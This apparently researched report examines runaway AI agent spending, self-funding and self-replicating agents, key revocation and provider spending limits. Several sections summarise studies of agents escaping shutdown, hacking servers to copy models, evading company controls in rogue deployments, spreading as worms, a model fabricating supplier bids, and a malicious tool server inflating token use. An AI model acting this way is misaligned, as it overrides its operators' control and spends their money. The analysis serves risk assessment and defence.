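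These counts are approximate. When a second person sorted the reports independently, the two raters agreed only moderately on the cause (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely on whether a report described a real overrun.

A retry loop becomes more expensive as it goes on, because each failure adds text that the harness resends with the next attempt. If the context starts at c tokens and each attempt adds k, then n attempts read this many input tokens:

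```
input = n × c + k × n × (n - 1) / 2
```

A loop that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 with each call uses 43.8 million tokens over 200 calls, about 11 times as many as if the context didn't grow. That costs $219 at $5 per million, or about $24 if the provider caches the repeated text and charges a tenth of the price for it. So one simple loop usually takes a while to become expensive. Khan describes a Claude Code user who lost $235 in four days to a loop in compaction, the process that shortens a conversation when it gets too long.

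Sometimes something other than the model keeps a loop going. In the *GPT-5.6* thread, one session started 76 times in 29 hours, and the logs contained no errors about quotas, rate limits or image generation. The user suspected that the client program couldn't keep a stable context and kept retrying. Telling the agent to stop after three failures wouldn't fix that kind of fault.

**Agents answering each other** can be harder to spot than retries because nothing has failed. Each message looks like a legitimate request, and each reply prompts another. A limit on the number of instances doesn't help when only two agents are involved.

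**Recursive spawning** can run up a bill faster than the other causes, because the number of instances can grow exponentially. It can also multiply the cost of the other causes. If 20 subagents meet the same broken tool, a loop that would have cost $24 costs $480.

**Checking while waiting** can use a surprising number of tokens. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* found that 52 of the 3,808 Codex sessions in an archive accounted for half of all input tokens. Those 52 used a goal mode that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and requires it to prove that it is still waiting by checking again. The model re-reads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens with each check. An agent that checks a job once a minute for eight hours, with a context of 300,000 tokens, reads 144 million tokens. Even at $0.50 per million tokens, that costs $72.

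**Oversized machines** aren't among Khan's eight causes, probably because the catalogue covers software for making model calls. An agent can overspend this way without a loop, because after a single bad decision about what to rent, the charges accumulate even if it does nothing more.

### Which cases people report

The largest loss Khan documents is about $2,150, reported by a single user. The most widely circulated stories involve sums more than 20 times as large. The difference is probably due partly to exaggeration and partly to large losses happening mostly to companies, which don't describe them in public bug reports.

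Khan makes clear that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. It covers only English-language, open-source projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, and Khan found projects and reports by searching for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". As a partial check, Khan examined 20 projects chosen by popularity and found candidate reports in 12 of them. This suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how many users or runs are affected.

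Khan also observes that the catalogue contains no overrun that anyone stopped before a user paid for it. This is nearly inevitable, because owners have little reason to report an agent that stopped at a limit after spending $3, and such cases rarely make the news.

Commercial interests add another bias. Security firms and companies that sell agent services have good reason to publicise a frightening bill, while a company that lost $50,000 may well want to keep it quiet. Users on flat subscriptions may never learn what a loop would have cost, because they see only that their allowance ran out early.

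Providers could produce a much better estimate by counting the accounts whose daily spending suddenly rose tenfold and whose owners then revoked a key or asked for a refund. This count would miss people who paid without complaining, but it would exclude heavy users like OpenClaw, who meant to spend the money.

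## Could an agent keep itself running on inference it buys?

An agent could in principle keep itself running this way, as long as it has money and a provider is willing to serve it. But most agents asked to support themselves have so far earned little or nothing. Researchers have had much more success getting agents to copy models onto other machines, but the agents in those experiments didn't have to pay for the machines.

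### The break-even condition

An instance lasts only while its income or credit covers its costs and nobody cuts off its access. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the financial half of this condition as:

```
E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value. The costs on the right are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

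An agent with savings can run at a loss for a while. If it starts with a balance of B, spends c a day and earns r a day, the money lasts B / (c − r) days. With no income, $5,000 lasts 11 days at $450 a day and more than five months at $30 a day.

An agent that uses someone else's key isn't funding itself. The key's owner pays, so the agent can keep running without breaking even until the owner stops paying or someone revokes the key.

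Agents need more than break-even to multiply. Suppose setting up a copy costs s, which covers a server, a deposit with the provider and a small reserve. An instance with a daily surplus of r − c can then fund (r − c) / s copies a day. Qu and colleagues' condition for a population to persist is that new copies start faster than companies shut existing ones down. Putting the two together gives:

```
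(r - c) / s > takedown rate
```

If an instance earns $40 a day and costs $30 a day to run, and a copy costs $100 to set up, it can fund one copy every ten days. The population grows if instances survive for 20 days on average and shrinks if they survive for five. If earnings fall to $32 a day, funding a copy takes 50 days, and surviving for 20 days is no longer enough. Earnings would probably fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same customers.

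### Buying inference or renting the machines

The July Codex session's scripts spent about $453 in one day. They were analysing images and videos, but the figure is reasonable for a very busy agent. An agent could instead rent hardware and run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two Nvidia H100 processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day.

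The Codex scripts' 62.2 million tokens average about 650 input and 70 output tokens a second over a day. Two H100s could probably serve a model of this size at that rate. Renting them would then have cost less than half as much as buying the inference, based on the July figures.

But hosted models have become much cheaper since then. At the prices given earlier, and with no discount for cached input, the same tokens would cost:

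| Way of running 62.2 million tokens in a day | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $686 |
| The July scripts, on GPT-5.5 | About $453 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $172 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two rented H100s | $120 to $192 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $9 |

GPT-6 Sol now costs about as much as the two H100s, and GPT-6 Luna costs far less. The hardware also costs the same when the agent is idle, while a metered API charges only for requests. An agent trying to save money would therefore usually buy inference. The main reason to rent hardware would be to avoid depending on a model provider.

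Continuous work can cost less than $450 a day. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that one 19-day run of a programming benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group, cost $2,600, or about $137 a day. An agent spending at that rate would have to earn roughly $50,000 a year to pay for its inference alone.

### What agents have earned

In the most direct test, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access. According to 80,000 Hours, it made $0 across four runs. If its inference cost $137 a day, it would have needed to earn $548 over the four days, about 11% of its starting money, to break even.

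This is good evidence that an agent with a few thousand dollars and an internet connection doesn't automatically become self-funding. It is weaker evidence about slower businesses, because a capable person with no customers or reputation might also earn nothing in four days.

80,000 Hours attributes results like this to poor judgement in messy, self-directed work. Agents do well when they can make many small attempts and get clear feedback after each one, but starting a business rarely allows that. In a separate experiment, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then offered them for sale to customers. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

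Newer models may do better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test in which Andon Labs had models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Opus 5 pursued profit by fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. A simulation leaves out much of what makes it hard to earn money, such as finding customers and opening a bank account. Real suppliers and payment companies would also tend to stop dealing with a business that behaved this way, so these tactics might not keep an agent funded for long.

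An agent's permissions can also prevent it from earning. havzer29, a developer promoting a framework for such experiments, asked an agent to generate real revenue and then to make $20,000 for charity. The agent had a browser, web search and scheduled tasks, and could draft emails but not send them. It had no banking access. It earned nothing, because every way it found to move money needed credentials. The result reflects the restrictions more than the agent's business ability, but it does show that a model key alone provides no way to receive money.

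Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, which might cover a cheap agent's inference. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. That rate is probably out of date, because models have improved a good deal since then. Qu and colleagues also point out that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and operating costs together. An agent that spends $150 on tokens to finish a $100 job has succeeded at the task, but it has $50 less to keep itself running.

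### Agents with wallets

Several projects in 2026 gave agents cryptocurrency wallets so the agents could pay for their own inference. A wallet works for this because anyone who has its secret key can spend from it, without needing a bank account in a person's name.

The best-known project is Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research, which describes it as self-improving, self-replicating and needing no human operator. The agent has to earn enough to cover its costs, and its documentation states, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy* explains that the program regularly checks its wallet balance along with its tasks, and spends less when the balance runs low.

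TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February interview in which Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, said thousands of agents were already running. He said they were trying to make money from prediction markets and online software, and were using up $1,000 server credits within minutes. These claims don't show that any of the agents made a profit.

The more specific accounts are discouraging:

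| Agent or group | Reported spending | Reported income or balance |
|---|---|---|
| samiopenlife | About $2,370 over 79 days | $50 earned |
| Fortune Cat, on Conway's servers | Not stated | About $7.61 in credits left after 230 hours |
| Most agents in one informal survey | $0.30 to $1 a day | Less than $100 held |
| daimon111, in the same survey | Low | More than $15,000 available to claim |

samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives the fullest ledger. The agent had a budget of $30 a day for inference. Its only income was from one contract, in the second week, to build a bot. It then tried five other channels:

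- A blogging platform banned its account.
- A second one suspended it.
- A third limited how often it could post.
- One marketplace for agents rejected all its bids.
- Another never had any work for it.

Revenue covered about 2% of costs, and the agent ran for 79 days only because someone kept funding it. Its post ends by promoting a $5 collection of essays, which would have to sell six copies a day to cover the $30 daily cost. The figures need some caution because the post is written in the agent's own voice and asks readers for money, though a writer seeking funds has little reason to hide a success.

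The account bans show that companies other than the model provider can stop such an agent. An agent that loses access to its customers will run out of money even if its model key still works.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat describes an agent on Conway's servers that pays for computing in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The agent was clearly close to running out of money, but the balance in the table doesn't show whether it had earned any.

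The survey in tioglo's *agent economy report* includes one agent, crustymacx, that reportedly has real customers who pay per request for trading signals. The agent with the largest treasury, daimon111, built it by launching a cryptocurrency token and collecting fees on trades. Qu and colleagues say most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually a token, which makes them vulnerable to changes in a platform's policies. An agent with $15,000 from a successful token could run for years on $1 a day, but it couldn't count on a copy of itself repeating that success.

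An agent that spends $1 a day also can't do much with a frontier model. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $1 buys enough tokens for about an hour of light coding. A cheaper model would let it do much more work, but customers may not pay for work they could get from the same model themselves.

**Having a wallet does not make an agent independent.** *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine the two technologies, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy, because operators can still shut down the models or servers it relies on. For example, according to an article published by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Automaton's agents pay Conway, whose server holds the keys to model providers such as OpenAI and passes the agents' requests on. Conway could therefore stop serving an agent that had plenty of money, and a provider that cut off Conway's keys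 could stop many agents at once.

### When the company pays

An agent working inside an AI company doesn't need an income, because the company already pays for its compute. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR combined this with its own evaluations, public reports and an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The evaluations included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to finding a way to mimic sunlight.

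METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards), and concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could access, set up machines to run agents, and hide this from a casual check.

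According to METR, however, agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. To last for weeks, an agent would have to keep its credentials working, create backup instances and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. It would also have to keep its cloud logs, billing records and command histories consistent with one another. Agents made obvious mistakes at this kind of work. When METR's researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's controls, the company's best internal models could barely tell which were effective.

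METR admits several limits:

- Any company could have left the study without METR disclosing it, up to the point of approving the release of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
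- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR openly says the reason is that it depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The limits probably affect what readers can learn about each company more than they affect the overall finding. Four companies completed the process, and METR promised to flag redactions that mattered to the risk assessment.

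The finding's age is a bigger problem, because companies now have much stronger models than those METR tested. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated on a large scale, though they still depended on runs that OpenAI had started and paid for.

METR's result suggests that an agent with inherited access can obtain compute for a while, but it doesn't show that the agent could cover the cost of that compute after losing the access.

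### Copying the model

Replication experiments test a different skill. In most of them, an agent has to get a model running on another machine, and the researchers check whether the copy works.

RepliBench is a set of 20 tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute and staying there. Some of the tests are close to buying inference, such as buying compute from a cloud company or passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models had reached a success rate above 60%.

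Models were best at obtaining compute and money and worst at the later stages. A real attempt would need to complete every stage in sequence. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of the four stages would get through all of them about 13% of the time. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified, so a model that passes a mock identity check might fail a real one. These results are old, and given the trend, current models would probably score higher.

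Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence together. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Leaving out runs in which the model refused the task, the results were:

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
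| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Refusals greatly lower some of these rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts. But rewording the task could often get around the refusals, so they wouldn't be much protection against a determined person.

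The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Given one prompt and no further human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, the prompt named the target, and every machine had the specialised processors a model needs. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck.

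*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether agents would escape being shut down. The researchers told each agent to keep its own service available on a computing cluster while an automated process kept reducing the number of running copies. The process would also remove any new copies started within the same deployment, so the agent had to create a separate one.

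Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven created the separate deployment that counted as an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20% of runs and made an excessive number of copies in 80%.

These agents were following an instruction to keep a service available, so the experiment is weak evidence that models want to survive. The models are also old, and the copies ran in the same cluster at the operator's expense, where someone with control of the cluster could have deleted them all. The result is more useful as a warning that an instruction like "keep this running" can lead an agent to use far more compute than the job needs.

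### Why copying weights is different from buying inference

In all of these experiments except parts of RepliBench, the agents used machines they didn't have to pay for. They showed they could copy a model, which is technically harder than replicating through a key but doesn't require income.

An agent that replicates through a key needs to copy only its harness, its notes and the key. These can fit on a cheap server with no specialised processor, while the Qwen model's weights alone take up about 119 GB. Once the harness starts, the new instance can call the same frontier model as its parent. An agent capable of the transfers in Air and colleagues' study could probably do this easily.

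In that study, Opus 4.6 made copies of Qwen because Claude models can't access their own weights through an API. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each require two people to approve access to the weights. An agent that used its key to run more copies of its own model would therefore preserve its abilities much better than one that installed an open-weight model, but every copy would add to the bill and depend on the same provider.

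An agent's ability to copy weights shouldn't be used to judge whether it can earn enough to support itself, or vice versa. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, as Claude models seem to have been in spring 2026.

Air and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer treat autonomous replication as a formal trigger for stronger safeguards. That may be reasonable when an agent replicates through a key, because the provider can interrupt it, but it is harder to defend when the weights have already left the company's control.

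### Can't the provider just revoke the key?

The provider can usually cut off the agent's access, which is the best reason to doubt that an agent could sustain itself on a hosted model for long. Revoking a key at OpenAI takes seconds. After that, the agent gets no new inference, however much money it has or however many servers it rents.

After revocation, though, the harness and its notes stay on whatever machine they occupy, and the agent can resume if the harness already has another key or someone supplies one. To end the activity permanently, the provider has to find the related accounts, and someone has to shut down the machines.

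**How long a key lasts** depends mainly on how soon someone notices its misuse. The July Codex charges and the $14,000 theft from a small agency each lasted one day, while Improvado's agent used its forbidden key over five benchmark runs. These cases are too few to establish a typical lifetime, and they overrepresent thefts expensive enough to notice. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's median detection time of ten days for company intrusions in general. At the rate of the July Codex charges, ten days of use would cost about $4,500.

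An agent that spends slowly might last much longer, especially on a large account. OpenClaw's spending of $1.3 million in one month averaged about $43,500 a day. An unapproved agent spending $450 a day would have added about 1% to that, too little to notice in the total. The same agent would be obvious on a hobbyist's account, where spending is normally $5 a day.

Owners may also hesitate to revoke a key that other programs need. Revoking Improvado's key would have stopped both the agent and the legitimate scripts that shared it.

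Identity checks could prevent an agent from opening a new account. Banks and some online services require customers to prove who they are, and an agent has no legal identity of its own. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-funding agents to rely on companies that accept cryptocurrency, and they name two that sell access to models this way, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. Buying through a reseller can make it harder for the original provider to know who is using its model, but the reseller is another company that can close the account.

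Checks at sign-up wouldn't stop an agent if a person opened the account and then gave it to the agent, as people do with Automaton-style projects. They also wouldn't stop an agent with a stolen key, since the key's owner has already passed them. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies also watch for unusual patterns of automated purchasing and require human verification for sensitive actions.

An agent that pays its bills and breaks no rules may give a provider little reason to intervene, since many legitimate businesses also run automated programs around the clock. Revoking an agent's keys works best once somebody has identified the agent as unwanted.

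**A second provider** would help an agent run longer, especially if the agent could replace revoked keys. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance each day of revoking the agent's key. With one key, the agent would last ten days on average. With two keys from different providers and no way to replace them, it would last about 15. If it could always replace a lost key by the next day while the other still worked, it would stop only when both providers revoked its keys on the same day. That has a 1% chance of happening each day, so the agent would last about 100 days on average.

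This calculation assumes that the providers act independently. If one warned the other, or if both closed accounts with the same suspicious payment details, most of the advantage would disappear. Sharing information about abusive accounts would therefore be unusually useful against agents with several keys. The agent would also need a way to replace a key, which takes money, an identity or another theft.

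An agent that runs an open-weight model doesn't need a model provider. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. The program spread by breaking into machines, and it ran its model on any that had a suitable processor. Over seven days, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average. There was no model key to revoke, and because the program used stolen computing power, each new copy cost the attacker nothing.

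This is the most serious exception to the argument that providers can stop these agents, because it removes the need for both income and a provider. But it depends on a supply of vulnerable machines with powerful processors that the agent can break into. The owners can disconnect the machines, fix the vulnerabilities or notice that a large model is running on them. If the agent rents machines instead, the break-even condition applies again, and the rental company can switch them off.

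An agent also gives up some ability by moving to open weights. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models around four to eight months behind the best closed models as of late 2025. A gap of that size mostly delays the problem, since an open model can eventually do what a frontier model does today.

Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control affects how common self-sustaining agents will be, but not whether they can exist. That seems right, but how common they are matters a lot. If providers usually found such agents within a week, an agent earning a few dollars a day would rarely last long enough to pay for a copy of itself.

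## Do spending limits stop an agent that keeps calling the model?

A hard limit at the provider stops an agent, usually a little after spending reaches the limit, if all of the agent's calls go through the account that has the limit. But several controls on a provider's billing page are not hard limits. A spending alert only sends a message, and automatic recharge buys more credit so the calls can continue.

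| Control | Who enforces it | Period | What the agent gets at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | Nobody; the provider notifies the owner | Usually a month | Normal answers |
| Hard limit | The provider | Usually a calendar month | An error on every call until the month ends or someone raises the limit |
| Prepaid credit | The provider | Until the credit runs out | An error on every call until someone buys more |
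| Automatic recharge | The provider, by charging the owner's card | A month, if the owner sets a maximum | Normal answers, as long as credit remains |
| Rate limit | The provider | About a minute | An error, usually with a time to wait |
| Per-run token budget | The harness | One run | In Codex, the harness aborts the agents' turns |

Whether the agent stops also depends on which key the provider refuses. If the agent itself runs on that key, it stops, because the harness can't get the next step from the model. If only the agent's script uses the key, the agent may still be running on another account and can read the error and look for a different way to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 did roughly this when it found the GPT-3.5 account empty.

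### What each provider does at the limit

OpenAI offers both spending alerts and hard limits, and an owner could easily set up an alert while expecting a hard limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, if the owner only enters a monthly amount, OpenAI sends notifications and keeps answering requests. If the owner also turns on a separate switch, "Enforce a hard limit", requests fail with a 429 error (the standard web code for too many requests) once recorded spending reaches that amount. A limit can cover all of an organisation's projects or only the traffic billed to one project.

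OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* gives a separate error code for each way an account can run out:

- The organisation has reached the ceiling that OpenAI assigned to it.
- The organisation has reached its own hard limit.
- The project has reached its hard limit.
- The prepaid credit is gone.

Retrying doesn't help with any of these until someone adds credit or changes the limit, or a new month begins. Refused calls produce no output, so a script that keeps retrying shouldn't add much to the model bill, but any machine it runs on still costs money.

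Anthropic also refuses requests once a spending limit is reached. Its *Rate limits* explains that owners can set a monthly limit for the whole organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of it. Requests over either limit return a 400 error (invalid request) with a message stating when access will resume. Anthropic also sets its own monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the account's tier. These return a 429 error, which client programs often handle by waiting and retrying. The retries fail until the first of the next month, when a forgotten script that was still retrying would start spending again without anyone restarting it.

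A spending limit on the default workspace might not count or stop some usage, including sessions on Anthropic's agent-hosting service and some use of Claude Code. The organisation's limit covers all of this usage, so it is safer to rely on for agents.

Google introduced project spending caps for its Gemini models in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Google's *Billing* warns that billing data can lag by around ten minutes and batch jobs and agent sessions may run past the cap. When a prepaid account's balance reaches zero, all keys in all its projects stop working but, as at OpenAI, the cutoff can come late and leave a negative balance.

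Providers' own spending limits protect new accounts best, because the limits rise as an account spends more. Google limits new paying customers to $250 a month and automatically raises this to $2,000 once they have paid $100 and three days have passed since their first payment. An agent that overspends for several days could therefore help raise its own limit.

### How far past a limit the spending can go

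Even a hard limit lets some spending through, because the provider has to count a call before it can act on it. The excess is roughly:

```
overshoot = rate of spending × (metering delay + time to cut off)
          + cost of requests in flight
```

The metering delay is the time a call takes to appear in the spending total. The time to cut off runs from then until the provider refuses new requests. Requests in flight are those the provider has accepted but not finished.

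At $50,000 an hour, roughly the ledger agent's rate, a total delay of ten minutes lets through $8,333, and a delay of a day lets through $1.2 million. If each call takes a minute, there is also a minute's worth of spending in flight at any moment, which adds $833. The same calculation for slower spending gives:

| Case | Rate per hour | Overshoot after 10 minutes | Overshoot after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
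| The July Codex scripts, $453 in a day | $19 | $3 | $453 |
| The small agency's stolen keys, $14,000 in a day | $583 | $97 | $14,000 |
| The ledger agent | $50,000 | $8,333 | $1,200,000 |

The last figure is a theoretical maximum. The ledger agent didn't run for a day, and a rate limit, a declined card or an alarmed employee would probably have stopped it before it spent a million dollars. But in all of these cases, the spending ended before a control with a day's delay could have taken effect.

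Cloud platforms often have delays this long. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that costs may pass a threshold before it can notify the customer. A customer can attach an action to a budget, such as removing permission to create new machines, but the action depends on the same late data. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, is slower still, and it doesn't stop spending that goes over a budget. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours and Azure compares it with budgets every 24 hours, so a warning could come about two days after the spending.

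Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a faster method. For certain services, Google estimates costs from list prices and uses the estimate to enforce the cap, instead of waiting about a day for the actual costs. The estimate leaves out discounts, so for customers who have them, the cap may take effect before their actual spending reaches it. Google still tells customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit, and charges them for any overrun.

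The cap should be lower than the acceptable loss by the overshoot, which is the most the agent can spend during the delay. Suppose an owner is prepared to lose $100 to an agent that can spend at most $60 an hour. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot is $10, so a cap of $90 is about right. With a one-day delay, it is $1,440, and no cap would keep the loss to $100. The owner would have to slow the agent down or monitor something other than cost.

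On AWS, alerts can monitor the agent's actions instead of its spending. InfoQ points out that the platform's activity log records a new machine or a model call within minutes, while the cost appears about a day later. In the DN42 case, an alert for large machines could have reached the operator soon after the agent started its first five, but someone would still have had to read it and act.

A gateway between the agent and the provider can also reduce the delay. Anthropic documents one that checks a developer's spending against their caps on every request, and refuses the request if the developer is over any cap. The refusal includes a header indicating that the client program should not retry. Most of the remaining overspending should come from requests already in progress when the developer reaches a cap, which could still be expensive if an agent runs many large requests at once.

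### A $600 limit and an $812 month

Before the July incident, the developer whose Codex session used an application's key had set a $600 organisation spending limit with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic recharges. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* reports that July spending still reached $812.47, 35% over the limit.

The $600 limit was probably only an alert, which could trigger messages but not stop the spending. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the addition of hard limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026, so when the scripts ran on 19 July, there was apparently no setting to make OpenAI enforce the limit.

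OpenAI's earlier changes would have made its spending limits easy to misunderstand. When it introduced monthly caps for projects in 2024, it told users on the settings page that it would reject requests over the cap (Willison, 2024). Later documentation, quoted in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, called the monthly budget a soft threshold and said that requests would continue "without interruption". In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, users complained that the organisation-level cap had turned into an alert without notice.

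A hard limit that took effect late fits the numbers less well. The scripts spent an average of about $19 an hour over the day, so at that rate a $212 overrun would mean the limit took effect 11 hours late. The developer gives times for one batch, which lasted 65 minutes. Even if the scripts had spent the whole $453 during that batch, the limit would have been about half an hour late. OpenAI describes overruns of its hard limits as slight.

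The $600 recharge cap probably had no effect that day, because the three recharges of $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52 came to only $329.25. The rest of the $453, about $124, presumably came from credit already in the account. Even a working recharge cap lets the account spend its opening balance and anything the owner buys by hand, on top of $600 of recharges, so the developer's two $600 settings would have allowed different totals.

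What happened later in the month is unclear. The developer photographed the settings page after July had ended. The hard-limit switch existed by then, but the developer doesn't mention whether it was on. A daily bill would show whether the account passed $600 on 19 July or only later, through ordinary use.

How much a $600 hard limit would have helped depends on when July's other usage, about $359, occurred. If all of it came before the incident, the limit would have stopped the scripts after $241 and saved $212. If all of it came afterwards, the scripts would have spent their full $453 without reaching the limit, which would instead have cut off the developer's own usage later in the month.

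A monthly limit works poorly against a burst like this because an agent can spend the whole month's allowance in a day, or two months' allowance in two days if the burst starts on the 31st. A daily cap of $20 allows the same $600 over a 30-day month but would have stopped the scripts at about $20. The gateway that Anthropic documents supports daily caps, while OpenAI's hard limits and Gemini's project caps are monthly.

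### Rate limits and caps on a single call

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can spend, so every delay in the formula costs less. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an agent can spend at most $8 a minute, or $480 an hour, so it would need just over an hour to reach the tier's $500 monthly cap. On the highest standard tier, it can spend up to $3,840 an hour.

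Those figures leave out tokens read from the cache, which Anthropic charges for but doesn't count toward these limits. The highest standard tier allows 13,000 requests a minute. If each one re-read 200,000 cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the cache reads alone would cost $2,080 a minute. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic doesn't guarantee that much capacity and the output limit would allow only about 60 tokens per answer. But an agent that keeps checking on a job also re-reads a long context to produce short replies, so a token rate limit can be a weak limit on its spending.

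Anthropic also limits how quickly an organisation's usage of a model can grow. This limit could slow a sudden expansion into hundreds of instances, but it doesn't apply to batch jobs. Each model or group of models has its own rate limits, so an agent with access to several could spend faster than any one limit allows.

Developers can also cap the output of each call, but that doesn't limit the total output of a run. The July scripts had a default cap of 24,000 output tokens per call. Their 1,917 requests could have produced 46 million tokens within that cap, which would have cost $1,380 at $30 per million. The requests averaged about 3,000 tokens each, so the cap probably made little difference.

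Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, connected agents to a malicious tool server, a program that offers the agent a tool and returns the tool's results. The server led the agents to make more calls, and longer ones, than their tasks needed, but still returned the right result at the end. They tested six models on 464 queries from two standard sets of tool-use tasks, capping each call at 16,384 output tokens.

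The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per query, a factor of 658. The smallest increase for any model was by a factor of about 65. The agents usually still completed their tasks. On one of the sets, the attack worked and Llama 3.3 still finished the task in 96.2% of queries, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. The gap was wider for most of the other models.

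The per-call cap worked as designed in these tests, but a run can contain any number of calls, and n calls capped at M tokens each can produce up to n × M tokens. With six calls the maximum is 98,304, and the highest average that Zhou and colleagues measured was 90,298. One inflated query would be easy to miss on a bill, since 57,255 tokens cost $2.86 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. A service handling 10,000 such queries a day would pay about $28,600 a day, compared with $44 normally.

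Caps on a whole session limited the cost but didn't reliably prevent the attack, which adapted by using as much of the allowance as it could. Software that checked the agents' behaviour flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, probably because each step looked like a necessary part of the task. Checking for a correct final answer wouldn't have caught it either.

The study used a simulator with fixed tool results, simple single-tool tasks, and models well behind current ones. A newer agent might notice that a tool was wasting its time. However, the multiplication would be the same for any model, and an ordinary retry loop can produce the same effect without an attacker.

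### Spending and damage outside the limit

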